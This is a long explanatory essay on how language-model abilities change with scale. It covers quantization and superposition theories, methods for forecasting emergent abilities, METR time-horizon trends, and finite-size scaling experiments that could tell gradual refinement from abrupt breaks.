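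The small difference between the two exponents implies very different scaling laws. An exponent of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, so halving the loss would take about 18 times as many quanta. With α = 0.083, it would take about 4,000 times as many. The measurement is therefore consistent with the model but only a weak test of it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that groups found in this way often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the model treats skills as independent when many build on others.

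Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, take up the second criticism. In their theory, the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to

difficulty given what it already knows / how often the skill is needed.

A network learning x⁸, for instance, might first learn to square a number and then apply that operation three times. Learning to square makes x⁸ easier to learn, so the order in which a network learns skills depends on more than their frequency.

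They first confirmed the basic effect on 64 parity tasks, where the loss on each task fell sharply but the weighted average fell over a range 22.6 times as broad as that of a typical task. Then they built 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one of which other tasks also used. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1, so a network that had learned neither could still be right three-quarters of the time by always answering 1, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Learning one parity settles the answer in half of all cases and reduces the average uncertainty to half a bit. The loss on the task they highlight levelled off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity. A curve that looks gradual on a single task can therefore be made of abrupt steps, as the quantization model requires for most tokens.

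The order of learning also depended on the data. When simple tasks appeared about as often as the tasks built on them, the network learned the simple ones first. When the built-up tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of those first, apparently by skipping the intermediate step. This counts against the idea that every network learns tasks in the same order. If a laboratory changes its mixture of text as it builds larger models, it may change the order in which they learn tasks as well as how many they learn.

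*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a scaling law in which parameters and unique text together limit the number of skills, since rereading the same text adds no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why designs that can represent more kinds of computation also have a lower loss. If a design makes some previously unlearnable discrete tasks learnable, the average loss over all tasks falls smoothly. The same reasoning would apply to extra layers, which let a transformer do longer chains of lookups.

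### Data that come in islands

Whether learning splits into discrete skills may depend more on the data than on the network. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) imagines all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbours if the same rule works for both. Two Shakespearean sonnets might be linked to each other but not to a chess game. Brill treats the links as random, so how the points connect becomes a standard problem in percolation theory, which physicists use to describe how liquid seeps through porous rock.

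If only a few neighbours share a rule, the grid breaks up into clusters. Above a critical proportion of links, one cluster spans the grid. At the critical point, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and Brill treats each cluster as a quantum. For data with six or more dimensions, the calculation gives α = 1. Above the critical point, a single rule covers most of the data, so a network mainly has to fit one surface more and more finely, as Bahri and colleagues' theory assumes.

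The two mechanisms can also operate together, so one network could gain discrete skills while refining an approximation. An island is a region that the network has to cover with small pieces, and extra capacity can go either to a new island or to a better fit on an old one. The best strategy is to start with the largest island and move on to the next when that helps more than further refinement. The number of islands learned determines the scaling law if individual islands are easy to fit, while the fineness of the pieces determines it if they are hard to fit.

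The theory is still far from real language models. Its exponent of 1 is about ten times the values researchers usually measure, although Brill counts effective degrees of freedom, and their relation to parameters is an open question. The only tests so far used a simple nearest-neighbour method on simulated islands.

### Features that share the same units

A rival explanation doesn't rely on missing skills. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, with at most a few thousand numbers at each position. It can do this through superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space those numbers define, but the directions overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies the effects of superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it.

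They varied weight decay to control how much superposition the network had. With strong weight decay, a network of width m represented little more than the m most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. This is essentially the quantization model.

With weak or negative weight decay, the network represented every feature, and its errors came from overlaps between the features' directions. If a network packs a great many directions into m dimensions as evenly as possible, the overlap between any two is about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it shrinks as 1/m. With 50,000 directions, the overlap is about 0.031 when m is 1,000 and 0.015 when m is 4,000, so quadrupling the width m cuts the error to about a quarter. This relationship held for many different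 distributions of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. All showed strong superposition, and their loss fell roughly as one over the width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss should fall as N^(−1/3). This agrees with the exponent of about one third that Succi and colleagues cite.

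On this account, a wider model has the same features as a narrow one but distinguishes them more clearly. This is very close to the Discretization Hypothesis, because the overlaps between features are a finite-size effect that vanishes at infinite width. But superposition explains only the error in how a model represents things. Liu and colleagues think skills are learned mainly in the transformer's layers, which their small network leaves out, so the quantization model could still be right about those layers. The one-over-width law also isn't universal, since the loss gap in Ghosh and colleagues' models shrank more slowly than that.

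### Infinitely wide networks can also learn in steps

It might seem that good evidence for the quantization model would be evidence against a continuous limit. A short calculation shows why it wouldn't be. Take a linear network with N hidden units and divide its output by N, the scaling that allows feature learning at infinite width. Its version of one component is

u = (1/N) × the sum over all units i of aᵢbᵢ.

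With the learning rate proportional to N, each weight obeys daᵢ/dt = bᵢ × (s − u) and dbᵢ/dt = aᵢ × (s − u). If all the weights start from the same small value, then

du/dt = 2u × (s − u).

This is the equation from the start of this section. It does not contain N, so a network with ten units and one with infinitely many have the same long wait and the same quick rise. Small random starting weights change the timing a little but keep the shape. Simon and colleagues report that infinitely wide networks that learn features, including nonlinear networks, often behave this way when their starting weights are small, acquiring some parts of a task before others.

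Whether learning happens in abrupt steps also depends on the choice of limit. If the network divides its output by √N instead, the error on each pattern decays exponentially from the start of training. Learning in steps, like feature learning, therefore looks like a finite-size effect only when compared with that limit.

The same holds in Nam and colleagues' model, which covers many skills at once. To derive how the loss falls with training time, they let both the number of parameters and the amount of data go to infinity. Each skill is still learned along its own S-shaped curve, and the loss still falls as a power law. Great depth need not remove the steps either. Saxe and colleagues found that, from suitable starting weights, an infinitely deep linear network learns with only a finite delay compared with a shallow one.

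Networks that gain skills in abrupt steps as they grow can also approach a limit. In the quantization model, skills form a list ordered from most to least common, and larger networks learn more of it. The limit is a network that has learned the whole list. Every finite network approximates it by leaving out the rarest skills, much as a coarse grid in a fluid simulation leaves out the smallest eddies.

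This argument holds only if a larger network keeps the skills of a smaller one. Michaud and colleagues assume it does, but note that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn. If networks' methods kept changing with size and never converged, there would be no single list of skills and no reason to expect a limit. Nanda and colleagues' network did replace one method with another, but during training, at a fixed size.

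## How well small models have predicted what larger ones can do

If larger networks keep the skills of smaller ones and add to them, studying small models should reveal something about large ones. Laboratories already rely on this when they use small models to choose a learning rate or fit a scaling law before training a large one. Their forecasts of loss have been very accurate. Forecasts of particular abilities have been less consistent, which could happen even if scaling only refined an approximation.

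### Why refinement does not guarantee a forecast

An engineer could have predicted turbulence in the simulated pipe from grids too coarse to show any. The formula for artificial viscosity gives the rate at which the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, and experiments on real pipes give the Reynolds number at which turbulence can last. Researchers can similarly fit a scaling law to the loss of language models, but they seldom know what loss an ability requires until someone trains a model that has it.

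Predictions can be far off even when the link between per-step error and task success is known. In the 100-step task from earlier, the smallest model gets 10 per cent of steps wrong. If that error falls with model size with an exponent of 0.5, a model 100 times larger completes the task 37 per cent of the time. It does so 20 per cent of the time if the exponent is 0.4, and 53 per cent if it is 0.6. A researcher fitting a curve to a handful of small models could easily get the exponent wrong by 0.1.

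Rare skills are even harder to predict from small models. If the quantization model is right, a small network's loss shows roughly how much remains to be learned, but not which skills.

### The case for expecting surprises, and GPT-4

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's argument that more is different to AI. He argued that most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending trends, but that trends in the field regularly break. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large datasets around 1995 (a gigabyte had cost more than $100,000 in 1981), and faster computers made it practical to train deep networks around 2015. More recent breaks were GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data.

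Steinhardt admitted that the list probably suffers from selection and recency bias. It also mixes different kinds of change. Storage and computing power changed which methods were worth using, and grokking comes with longer training. Only the GPT-3 example concerns an ability gained by making a network larger. Its score on a translation test rose from about 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. The list is a good reason to expect surprises from AI research, but weak evidence about what happens when one kind of network gets bigger.

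The best evidence for extending trends came a year later, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fit to forecast its final loss on a body of internal computer code, and the forecast was very accurate.

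OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. For a group of HumanEval problems, OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as α × C^(−k), where C is training computation and α and k are positive constants. Suppose k is 0.2 and a small model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, so that −log(pass rate) is 4.6. A thousand times more computation would divide this by about 4, raising the pass rate to about 31 per cent. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and most of the forecasts were close, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

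OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's coding performance left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because it can't fit a curve to success rates of zero. OpenAI therefore predicted how a weak ability would improve, which is easier than predicting when a new one will appear. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes no such forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth.

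Extending a trend from smaller models can predict a change in the wrong direction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a gamble was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

A small model that scores zero may still succeed once in 100,000 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated such rates with a procedure they call PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers to a question until one or two pass. If it takes K attempts to get r passes, the estimated success rate is r/K. The limit was usually 100,000 attempts.

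The next step is a formula for how the rate should grow. If the loss on every token of an answer falls as the same power of model size N, and could in principle reach zero, then compounding gives

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

which is the same form that OpenAI used. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line, so researchers can fit it to small models and extend it.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of data. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of models with 2.4 billion. One forecast used a single curve for the whole test. The other fitted each question separately and, where successes were too rare, used the model's loss on the right answer.

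| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the actual success rate. An error of a fifth is still impressive on a task that the model completes once in 400 attempts, since an ordinary test would probably have recorded a zero. But the well-known 0.05 per cent error is the best of four results, and the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the biggest one used for fitting. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to measure.

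On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, success rose smoothly but departed from the formula, growing faster and faster compared with the straight line. Hu and colleagues proved that compounding cannot cause this. When a task has many steps that each follow the formula, the easy steps improve quickly at first, then the hardest one limits overall success, so growth slows relative to the line.

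They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task and rely on whichever works best. In an invented example of how this would affect a forecast, one circuit succeeds with probability exp(−8 × N^(−0.1)) and another with probability exp(−20 × N^(−0.5)), where N is the model's size relative to the smallest model.

| Relative size of model | Slowly improving method | Quickly improving method |
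|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 53% |

A researcher whose largest model had a relative size of 5 would see little except the slowly improving method, even with 100,000 attempts per question. They would forecast about 0.6 per cent for a model of size 100, but the true figure would be more than 20 times higher, because the small models show almost no trace of the method that matters at larger sizes. The example is consistent with the approximation view, since both methods get steadily closer to perfect.

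Hu and colleagues could fit a curve of this kind to their results, but they did not predict one in advance. They describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

### Fine-tuning a small model to find the threshold early

Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that it lets weaker models do better than guessing on tasks that otherwise only stronger ones can do. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They turned this into a forecasting method by describing each score as

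score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the rate of improvement once it starts. The score stays flat until the loss falls to E, the threshold. After fine-tuning on D examples, the threshold is at

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

with k, α and C fitted to the results. The team then extended this curve down to the few examples that a prompt normally contains, which gives the expected threshold without fine-tuning.

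The method was tested on MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. It was fitted to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which did no better than guessing without fine-tuning. The true thresholds came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts of the threshold loss were within 0.1 nats of the true value.

Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead this method could predict by discarding the better copies until the forecasts failed. On MMLU and the mathematics problems, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. On the other two tasks, the models needed about half that computation. OpenAI predicted HumanEval results across a 1,000-fold difference in computation, but its small models already had some of the ability.

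The team also made a forecast that no one has checked. On APPS, a hard programming test, the LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved only 0.04 per cent of problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 per cent. The team's method put the threshold 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of only 0.1 nats near that size would put the predicted number of parameters off by a factor of nearly three.

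Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. They also expect fine-tuning to help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents. All four thresholds were known to exist before anyone tried to predict them. The method assumes that a threshold exists and estimates its location, so these tests don't show whether it can be used to identify abilities that larger models will never gain.

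### Forecasting from many public models

Training a series of models is expensive, and a typical series has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this cost by using 77 public models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so size alone is a poor guide when comparing models across them. The team looked for a better measure in scores on standard tests, and found that three combinations of these scores explained about 97 per cent of their variation. One combination, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80 per cent by itself.

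Within each family, these measures rise in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. The score on a new task then follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β · S + α))),

where S lists the three measures and the other constants come from the fit. Suppose a tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to the expression β · S + α. A model that scores 2 per cent would be followed by models that score 13, 53 and 89 per cent. With only two or three models in a family, that could easily look like a jump.

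Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It correctly predicted where scores would rise on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, with far smaller squared errors than forecasts based on computation alone. It also predicted GPT-4's score as an agent (a system that takes actions over many rounds) from models that scored much lower. Because these models already existed, the team published its formulas in May 2024 so that it could test them on later models. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up that September on 20 newer models, the largest with 405 billion parameters.

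This is the strongest published record of predicting such abilities, partly because the team committed to its predictions in advance. But it mainly shows that a model's score on one test can be predicted from its scores on others. Forecasting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet requires predicting those other scores first, and a new training method could change them. The arithmetic tasks also needed a special adjustment, because by 2024 so many small models were nearly perfect at them that the usual test would have been trivial.

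The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that used simpler, related tests as early indicators of what larger models can do. Emergent abilities were harder to predict this way than other abilities, but not impossible.

### How often a single task follows a clean trend

Successful forecasts usually concern tasks that researchers chose because they suited the method. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines an earlier study's results on 46 tests to find out how common such tasks are. Only 18 of the tests (39 per cent) had scores that improved smoothly as the loss fell and followed a simple curve closely enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose sharply along an S-shaped curve that is difficult to extrapolate.

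The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), had reached a much more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments. It predicted the average error over 17 of the tests, which is far steadier than the error on individual tests. Even so, the models needed to fit this average took about ten times as much computing time to train as those needed to fit the loss.

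*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent scores a point if the three wrong options get about 23 per cent each, but scores nothing if one of them gets 40 per cent. A forecast therefore has to cover how probability shifts among the wrong options as well as how much the right one gets.

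An irregular trend can come from how a test is set up rather than from the ability being tested. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups had both used. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. The decline may have come from the setup, which matters because an ability that rises and then declines with scale could count against the Discretization Hypothesis.

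The 39 per cent figure applies to one set of models and tests, and better methods might raise it. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends and found that most left out details other researchers would need to reproduce the fits.

### Trends over time

Much of the current evidence plots ability against date rather than model size. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as how long human experts typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving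 exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even forecasters who work closely with the data have had trouble predicting this trend. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for faster recent progress and predicted that the record would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra thought her prediction was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

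Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the two models at the top of it, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Neither measure can show whether individual abilities arrive gradually. If a model suddenly masters one task in a set of 200, its average rises by only half a percentage point. Many abrupt gains on different tasks can therefore produce a smooth average, just as they produce a smooth loss curve in the quantization model.

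An average can also hide abilities that lag behind. Newsroom America reports that some of METR's November tests required judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Hong tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Faster progress over time also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because laboratories may change the data, the training method and the tools a model can use, as well as the number of parameters, from one model to the next. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted these subjects with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data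 to be a sensitive test.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI models now contribute to AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's work on AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from larger models and how much from better methods.

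A model that beats a trend over time is not evidence of a break in how performance changes with model size. Showing such a break would require varying the size while holding the methods fixed.

### Whether anyone could prove the surprises wrong

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise a more basic objection to the idea that scale brings unforeseen abilities. They separate two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law with computation, which is easy to test because the loss might stop falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. No result can contradict this unless someone specifies which abilities will appear and when. A new ability would confirm the hypothesis, but if none appeared, its supporters could always say that a larger model was needed.

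They are right about the strong hypothesis as they define it, which requires emergent abilities to be unpredictable, so every successful forecast removes an ability from the list of emergent ones. But the objection is weaker against a claim about a named ability. Snell and colleagues' forecast that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS problems at around 325 billion parameters could be wrong, and Ruan and colleagues' published formulas could have failed on the newer models.

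The same standard should apply to people who think that scale only refines an approximation. They can explain any surprise afterwards by saying that the smaller models were too coarse, and believers in emergence can count any surprise as support for their view. Evidence does little to test either view unless its supporters have predicted whether a model of a particular size will have a particular ability.

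Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use several kinds of metric. They add that a claim that a model has a named ability is only as reliable as the test for it. People who score well on one intelligence test tend to score well on others, which is part of the reason for thinking that the tests measure something general. This need not hold for language models, so a model's high IQ score may mean very little. Ruan and colleagues found that one factor explains most of the variation among models on standard benchmarks, which is some evidence that models have a general ability too, but it doesn't show that tests designed for people measure that ability.

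### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for forecasting and said it hoped that registering predictions before training large models would become a common goal. Developers and governments need time to prepare if a model is about to become good at something like deception or writing malicious software, and they can't predict that from a smooth fall in loss.

The forecasting methods can also serve as safety tests for known dangers. A developer can sample a model thousands of times to look for rare successes, since a success rate of one in 100,000 may be the start of a steep rise. It can also fine-tune the model on a harmless version of the task to see whether the ability is close. Based on Snell and colleagues' results, the warning would come when training has used between a quarter and a half of the computation needed to reach the threshold. If the next model uses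 ten times as much computation as the last, testing only finished models could miss the threshold, so the developer would also have to test copies saved during training.

These methods don't help predict an ability that nobody has thought of, because they all start from a list of questions. The best precaution is probably to test the finished model broadly instead of relying on results from smaller models. Hu and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to the early stage of an ability may stop applying once a stronger circuit takes over in a larger model.

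Broad testing depends on having tests that are hard enough. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, the newest model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a safety limit of 20 hours could not have told from that estimate whether the model had exceeded it.

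## Experiments that would tell refinement from a break

When a forecast fails, an ability may have appeared abruptly, or researchers may only have extended the wrong curve. Four kinds of experiment could better separate these explanations. They have to test whether abilities improve gradually with scale or abruptly. They also have to test whether the continuous limit has the abilities that large networks have, because a break in the trend would not by itself refute the Discretization Hypothesis.

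### Whether a transition sharpens as the system grows

Finite-size scaling is a standard method in physics for telling a true transition from a steep but smooth rise. Physicists measure the same change in systems of several sizes and check whether it gets steeper as the system grows.

A majority vote shows how this works. Suppose a committee has n members, where n is odd, and each member is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is approximately

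Φ(2 × (p − ½) × √n),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

| Members | Chance the majority is right when p is 55% | Values of p over which that chance rises from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 32% to 68% |
| 101 | 84% | 44% to 56% |
| 1,001 | more than 99.9% | 48% to 52% |

The rise gets steeper with every added member, and all the curves cross at p = ½, where any committee is right half the time. The formula depends on p and n only through (p − ½) × √n, so stretching each curve's horizontal axis by √n puts the curves on top of one another. Physicists call this a collapse. A committee of 1,001 whose members are right 50.5 per cent of the time does as well as a committee of 11 whose members are right 55 per cent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form, apart from small corrections:

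score = F((λ − λc) × s^(1/ν)),

where s is the size of the system, λ is the quantity the experimenter adjusts, λc is the threshold, and ν sets how fast the transition sharpens. For the vote, λc is ½ and ν is 2.

If the 1,001 members instead belong to 11 blocs of 91, and everyone in a bloc votes alike, the majority is right only 63 per cent of the time, and making the blocs larger doesn't change this. A rise that stays this broad no matter how large the system becomes is a crossover. Researchers should find crossovers if scale improves abilities only gradually, and transitions that keep sharpening as systems grow if scale produces breaks.

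With networks, size often has to serve as both λ and s. An experimenter who plots test scores against the number of parameters has used size for the horizontal axis and has no second size to vary to check for sharpening. In the vote, if p stays at 55 per cent while the committee grows, the majority goes from slightly better than chance to almost always right. If p is 51 per cent, the same improvement takes about 25 times as many members. On a logarithmic axis, the second curve is the first shifted to the right, and no steeper. Neither curve shows the threshold at p = ½.

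Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* by keeping the network fixed. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, treated the modulus as the size of the system, and varied the share of possible sums in the training set. They tested moduli from 53 to 397, with 50 random seeds for each combination of modulus and training share. They measured how strongly the network's internal representations were concentrated in a few directions, rather than measuring accuracy.

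The change became steeper as the modulus grew. The team also measured a ratio that should be the same for every modulus at a true threshold. Its curves for different moduli crossed when the training set held about 39 per cent of the sums, or 42 per cent in a finer set of measurements. The variation between seeds kept growing with the modulus, and a curve that levels off fitted it much worse than one that keeps rising. This is good evidence for a transition, but it does not establish whether the transition was continuous or a jump. The moduli span less than a factor of ten, and attempts at a collapse, which rescales the results for different moduli onto a single curve, were unreliable. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), however, reports a collapse across moduli in 350 runs of a network with 500 units.

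But these experiments enlarged the task, not the network. Bi and colleagues rejected width, depth and parameter count as measures of size because changing them changes the model instead of enlarging one system. That objection is weaker under μP, where networks approach the same limit as they widen. A better test of network size would vary the amount of data at several μP widths and check whether performance rises more steeply with data in wider networks.

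A collapse can also be easier to obtain than it looks. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) treats the size of the training set as the system size and fits its loss curves with two different scaling formulas. Under one of them, ν is 8 or more, so ten times as much data would narrow the transition by only about a quarter, which is hard to distinguish from no narrowing at all.

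Evidence for a break is more convincing if a theory predicts where the threshold will move. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an invented language in which only certain properties can go with certain entities (a man can walk but a telephone can't). Their theory predicts that the data needed for the jump grows as the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. Doubling both numbers should therefore double the data needed, and their experiments showed a shift of the predicted kind.

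### A break in model size with a smooth cause

Researchers can also vary the mixture of training text separately from network size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Small models memorised almost none of the biographies, but above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60 per cent. The critical size was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture.

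Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up a fifth of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing from them, even after about 3,000 passes over each one. The transitions also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so the scoring does not explain them. These transitions are among the clearest published candidates for a break as model size increases.

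Gu and colleagues explain it as a choice about how to use limited capacity. Let M be the model's capacity and r the share of biographies in the mixture. Suppose the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, and that each unit of capacity spent on biographies reduces the loss on them by b. Biographies become worth storing when

r × b > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1).

The right-hand side is the value of using one more unit of capacity for web text, and it falls smoothly as the model grows. Once it drops below the left-hand side, extra capacity is best used for biographies. If α is 0.1, doubling the capacity cuts the critical ratio of biographies to web text by slightly more than half. Gu and colleagues confirmed a power law of this kind for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia.

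A model that always makes the closest approximation its capacity allows can still gain a body of knowledge abruptly. The experiment also shows that changing the mixture of training text can move a threshold and look like an effect of model size, which is a confounder for every test in this section.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one

Finite-size scaling can also compare whole training runs. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the pixels of small images. They gave each model the amount of data that made the best use of its computation, then rescaled each loss curve so that training ran from 0 to 1 and the reducible loss ended at 1.

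The curves for different sizes became nearly identical. When the learning rate decayed to zero by the end of training, then for much of the run they varied less across sizes than the original curves of a single size varied across random seeds.

A short calculation explains most of this. In suitable units, let the loss after t tokens with N parameters be

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν).

Computation is best spent when training ends at the point where μ × t^(−μ) = ν × N^(−ν). With r now standing for ν/μ, the rescaled loss a fraction x of the way through training is

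(r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

The result no longer depends on the number of parameters. For example, if μ and ν are both ½, every model's reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks fall behind wide ones as training goes on. Qiu and colleagues found that when data and model size grew together, models of different sizes made the same relative progress throughout training, which supports the idea of a joint limit. But any process that produces these power laws would give the same result, including one that learns many skills, each abruptly. The result also concerns only the shape of the loss curve. A larger model still ends with a lower loss, and may be able to do things that a smaller one can't.

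When curves fail to collapse, the training settings are the first thing to check. In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments, using the same learning rate at every width instead of μP prevented the collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, increasing width and depth together. Their curves collapsed, but those of the Llama 2 models did not, because the data per parameter and the effective memory of the optimiser varied with size. In one of their runs, a departure from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

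### Training the same network many times

The repetition skill in Pythia showed how luck can look like a break when researchers train only one model of each size. Suppose a network has a 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent chance of learning a skill at four increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one network of each size has a 71 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, even though the chance of learning the skill rises gradually.

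Training many networks at each of several sizes, with different random seeds, would distinguish refinement from a break. If performance improves gradually with size, the scores at each size should form a single group, which shifts upward for larger networks. If each network instead either learns the skill or doesn't, the scores should form two groups whose proportions change with size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 200 seeds for each size of a small transformer. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using a format that gave some help, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores split into a low group and a high group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of networks scoring above 20 per cent rose more gradually. The split remained when the team replaced exact-answer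 scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

So the jump in a typical network's score came mostly from a gradual change in the odds. However, the split appeared abruptly, when networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. One-layer networks scored perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums, even when the team widened them. There seems to be a minimum size for this skill, well below the size at which most networks learn it.

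Measuring how often networks succeed takes many seeds. If half of all networks succeed, an estimate from ten seeds has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 seeds. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds for each Pythia model, which is enough to show that luck matters but not to measure how the probability of success changes with model size.

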